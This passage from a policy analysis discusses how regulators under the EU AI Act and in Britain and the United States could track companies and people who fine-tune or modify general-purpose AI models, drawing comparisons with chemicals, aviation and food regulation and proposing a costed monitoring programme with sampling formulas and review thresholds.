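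Article 91 also lets the Commission request information that its scientific panel needs for the panel's own tasks, even when the Commission isn't checking a provider's compliance. The panel has 60 independent experts and first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the panel wanted to study fine-tuning as a source of systemic risk, it could make a reasoned request for the numbers. The Commission would then have to decide whether obtaining them was necessary and proportionate.

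### Modifiers who are not providers

Modifying a model doesn't by itself make someone subject to these powers. The powers to request information, evaluate models and order changes all apply to providers of general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also notes. A modifier who stays below the one-third threshold and doesn't otherwise change the model significantly isn't a provider.

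To decide whether a company like Cursor is a provider, the Commission needs to know how much compute the company used, but it has the formal power to request this information only from providers. It could send Cursor a request based on the company's published figures, but Cursor could dispute that it has to answer. The Commission could also ask Cursor informally, or ask the provider of the original model, who may know little about what Cursor did. A short amendment letting the Commission request compute figures from any company it has reason to think may be a provider would close this gap without placing any duty on ordinary modifiers.

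The Act does reach modifiers who turn a model into a finished product. National authorities supervise most AI systems, including applications built on someone else's model. They enforce the Act's bans and its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. Since 2 December 2026, the banned systems have included "nudification" apps and others that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. A company that fine-tunes an image model and sells it as such an app is therefore breaking the law, however little compute it used. It is less clear whether someone who uploads only an adapter has supplied an AI system.

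The AI Office has opened several reporting channels, but they weren't designed to find modifiers. People who build products on a general-purpose model can complain about that model's provider, employees can report violations in confidence, and the public can complain about AI systems the Office supervises.

The AI Office needs no special power to test models on public hubs, because anyone can download them. Its staff could start with published derivatives immediately. The main constraint is money and people. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff when they published the final text in July 2025. They also complained that nobody there had the job of following new developments in AI. Their statement appears with the chapter in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

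### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which its lead drafters assumed would cover about 5 to 15 providers.

Signatories agree to monitor a model from release until withdrawal. Suggested methods include collecting information about breaches of the model's terms of use and the incidents that follow, and using watermarks or metadata to trace its outputs. Signatories must also review police and media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents. They must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The second version is useful for studying modification because it shows what a model can do once someone has removed its refusals.

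These commitments produce much less information about open-weight models, because their developers have no logs of what other people do with them. The code also lists nine kinds of information an incident report should contain. The list doesn't include whether someone had modified the model, although a thorough account of the root cause ought to mention it. The list is a minimum, so the AI Office could add a question about modification to its reporting form without a new law.

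### Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical staff to test modified models, but the code's drafters point out that it has no regulation to enforce. The Office for National Statistics can compel firms to answer business surveys, and Ofcom can demand information from online services that host users' uploads, probably including some model hubs. Neither is known to collect figures on people who modify models.

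In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models with developers' cooperation and could test public derivatives in the same way. The Census Bureau is better placed to count modifiers. Adding the missing question about fine-tuning to its business survey would probably be the cheapest improvement available to either government.

### How other industries keep track of changes

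Other regulators have dealt for decades with firms that alter someone else's product. Williams and colleagues describe the rules for aircraft, medicines and food. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, is another comparison because it requires some users of a chemical to report to the authorities.

| Scheme | What triggers the duty | Data obtained | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (REACH) | A firm uses a substance outside the conditions its supplier assessed | The firm's identity, the substance, the supplier and a short description of the use | Suppliers know their customers; nobody knows who downloads a model |
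| Aircraft (supplemental certificates) | A major change to a certified design | Tests of how the change affects the whole aircraft | Every aircraft has a registration number and an owner; copies of a model have neither |
| Medicines (graded approval) | Any change to a licensed drug, with the procedure depending on its risk | Notice of minor changes, full evidence on major ones | Regulators can sort drug changes by type; similar fine-tuning runs can have very different effects |
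| Food (one step back, one step forward) | Buying or supplying food as a business | The supplier and business customer for each product | A modifier can name the parent model but not the people who download the result |

The chemicals rule, REACH, is the closest match for what a regulator needs. A supplier of a hazardous substance tells its customers the conditions in which it is safe to use. A customer has nothing to report unless it goes outside those conditions, in which case it normally has to write its own safety assessment and notify the European Chemicals Agency. An original developer could likewise publish a list of modifications it has tested, so that only people who go beyond the list would have to report. This would spare most modifiers from reporting and give developers a reason to test the common kinds of fine-tuning.

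REACH exempts firms that use less than a tonne of a substance a year from writing the safety assessment. This makes sense for chemicals because a small quantity usually limits the harm. A similar exemption for small modifications to AI models would be a mistake, because someone can remove a model's safeguards for a few dollars and the modified model can then be copied to a million computers at no further cost.

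In aviation, once a company has a supplemental certificate for a change, airlines can make that change to many aircraft of the same type. An AI regulator could similarly test a popular adapter once instead of asking every user to test it again. But adapters can interact, so two that are harmless separately may be harmful together. Aviation authorities also distinguish minor changes, which don't appreciably affect such things as weight, structural strength or reliability, from major ones, and may treat a very extensive change as a new aircraft. They can make these distinctions because engineers know how weight and strength affect safety. Nobody can yet do the same for fine-tuning, where training on ordinary mathematics data can weaken a model's refusals.

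Few compliance rates for duties like these have been published, and the best-known figures for food show poor compliance. In 2009 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services tested an American rule similar to the European one by trying to trace 40 products. Investigators could trace only five through every stage of the supply chain, and 59 per cent of the facilities involved hadn't kept all the required records, even though they were registered businesses with premises that an inspector could visit.

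Small gaps compound over a long lineage. If each modifier had an 80 per cent chance of naming the parent model correctly, a five-generation lineage would be complete only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). Comparing weights can restore many of the missing links, an option food inspectors don't have. But tracing can't support a recall as it does for food, because a hub can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

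The regulation of explosive ingredients is a better precedent for fine-tuning services. EU rules require companies that sell chemicals such as ammonium nitrate to check that buyers have a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. Companies that fine-tune models for customers also deal with each customer directly, so they could make similar checks and reports. But chemical sellers can usually tell what they are selling, whereas harmful training data may look innocent.

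### A monitoring programme for one year

A government could combine four of these instruments without imposing a duty on most modifiers. It would start before announcing any rule on modifiers.

In an **annual census of hubs**, officials would count publishers and compare weights as described earlier. The results would replace two of the assumed figures in the estimate of the number of modifiers. The census would also give officials a list of models to choose from for testing.

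**Tests on a random sample of derivatives.** The sample should consist of language models that someone has fine-tuned, merged or changed with an adapter. Officials should sample quantized copies separately, because these would otherwise make up much of the sample. Image models also need a different test, since their harm usually depends on whom they depict rather than on whether they refuse requests.

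The size of the sample depends on how precise the answer has to be. If the true share of models with weakened safeguards is p and the acceptable margin of error is m, the number of models to test is

**n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²**

The 1.96 comes from the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. To estimate a share of 1 per cent to within half a percentage point, p is 0.01 and m is 0.005, so n is 3.84 × 0.0099 ÷ 0.000025, or about 1,522. The sample size would be almost the same whether the hub held half a million derivatives or five million. Some models won't run, and if one in five fails, officials would need to draw about 1,900.

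One per cent is a realistic share to plan for. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories of language models with weakened safeguards, equal to 2.7 per cent of the 320,065 parent-child links that Laufer and colleagues counted. The comparison is rough because more than half of the repositories were repackaged copies and the links include image models.

Officials would also have to define "weakened". They could, for example, send each model 200 dangerous requests and call it weakened if it answers at least 20 percentage points more of them than the original developer's release does. If the original answers 5 per cent and the derivative 25, the gap is almost six standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Officials should compare each model with the original release and not with its immediate parent. Someone who fine-tunes a model that has already lost its safeguards may change nothing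 further, so the result would look safe compared with its parent. Officials should separately record derivatives of models that were released without any safeguards.

Suppose that the automatic test catches 90 per cent of weakened models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, as in the earlier example. If 1 per cent of the 1,522 models are weakened, the test would flag about 29, and only 14 of those would actually be weakened. Staff would have to check each flagged model by hand, which is manageable at this number. Without that check, officials would report that almost 2 per cent of models were weakened, nearly twice the true figure.

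**Reports from fine-tuning providers.** Each company that sells fine-tuning would report once a year how many customers had used more than 10²¹ FLOP to modify any one model, and how many of those had passed 10²² and 10²³. On rented H100 chips running at half their peak speed, 10²¹ FLOP costs about $1,700, so the reports would leave out nearly all hobbyists. They would include Meditron's 70-billion-parameter version, which took 2 × 10²² FLOP. Providers would add together a customer's jobs on the same model, so nobody could stay below the threshold by splitting the work. The reports wouldn't include customers' names or training data.

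The reports would count a firm twice if it used two providers and would miss any firm that rented bare machines. They would also miss small jobs that remove safeguards, which can use about 5,000 times less compute. But they would show how quickly the number of serious modifiers is growing and how many are approaching the legal thresholds. Providers could begin reporting voluntarily, but a complete count would need a new law, because the AI Act's information powers don't cover a company that only fine-tunes other firms' models and isn't itself a provider under the Act.

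Incident reports could include a field for whether the model had been modified. The person filling in the report would choose between an unmodified model, changed weights, other changes such as hidden instructions, and "unknown", and say how investigators had identified the model. Authorities would publish the number of incidents they examined alongside the number involving modified models.

The tests would cost about $152,000 at the $100 per model assumed earlier for screening. Six staff at $150,000 each, including overheads, would bring the total to just over $1 million a year. Most modifiers wouldn't have to do anything. With a universal register, they might spend $5 million worth of time, not counting the cost of reading the entries, so the total here is far lower, though it rests on assumed costs.

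### Results that should lead to a review

Officials should decide in advance which results would make them reconsider duties on modifiers, as NTIA recommended for open-weight models. The figures here are illustrative, and a government more worried about one kind of mistake than the other could change them.

For the sample of 1,522, a natural threshold is 1 per cent of derivatives having weakened safeguards. If the automatic test catches 90 per cent of these derivatives, 22 or more confirmed cases would make it very likely that the true share is above 1 per cent, and 6 or fewer that it is below. Anything from 7 to 21 would be inconclusive, and it would then be sensible to test a larger sample. Repeating the survey each year would detect a rise from 1 to 2 per cent more often than not, but would probably miss a rise to 1.5 per cent.

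Twenty-two confirmed cases should lead to a review even if nobody has traced any harm to those models, because nobody can withdraw them later. Ten incidents in a year in which the modification clearly made a difference should also lead to a review, because they could represent a thousand harmful incidents if only one in a hundred is ever proven, as in the earlier invented example. A single death or serious attack on infrastructure should be enough if it depended on a modified model. Growth in the number of repositories should not trigger a review by itself, since software agents alone could cause it.

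The review would then need to establish why the models in the sample had weaker safeguards. Model cards would often show the reason, because people who remove safeguards on purpose tend to advertise it, and officials could contact the other makers through the hub. If most of the damage was accidental, a duty to test models after fine-tuning could prevent much of it, and the makers would probably comply. If most of it was deliberate, that duty would mainly burden people who are already careful, and the government would do better to act through hubs or make it a crime to supply models built for a particular harm. With only 22 cases, the estimate of how many were accidental would be imprecise. If 16 looked accidental, the true proportion could be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths, so officials would want to look for more cases before writing a rule.
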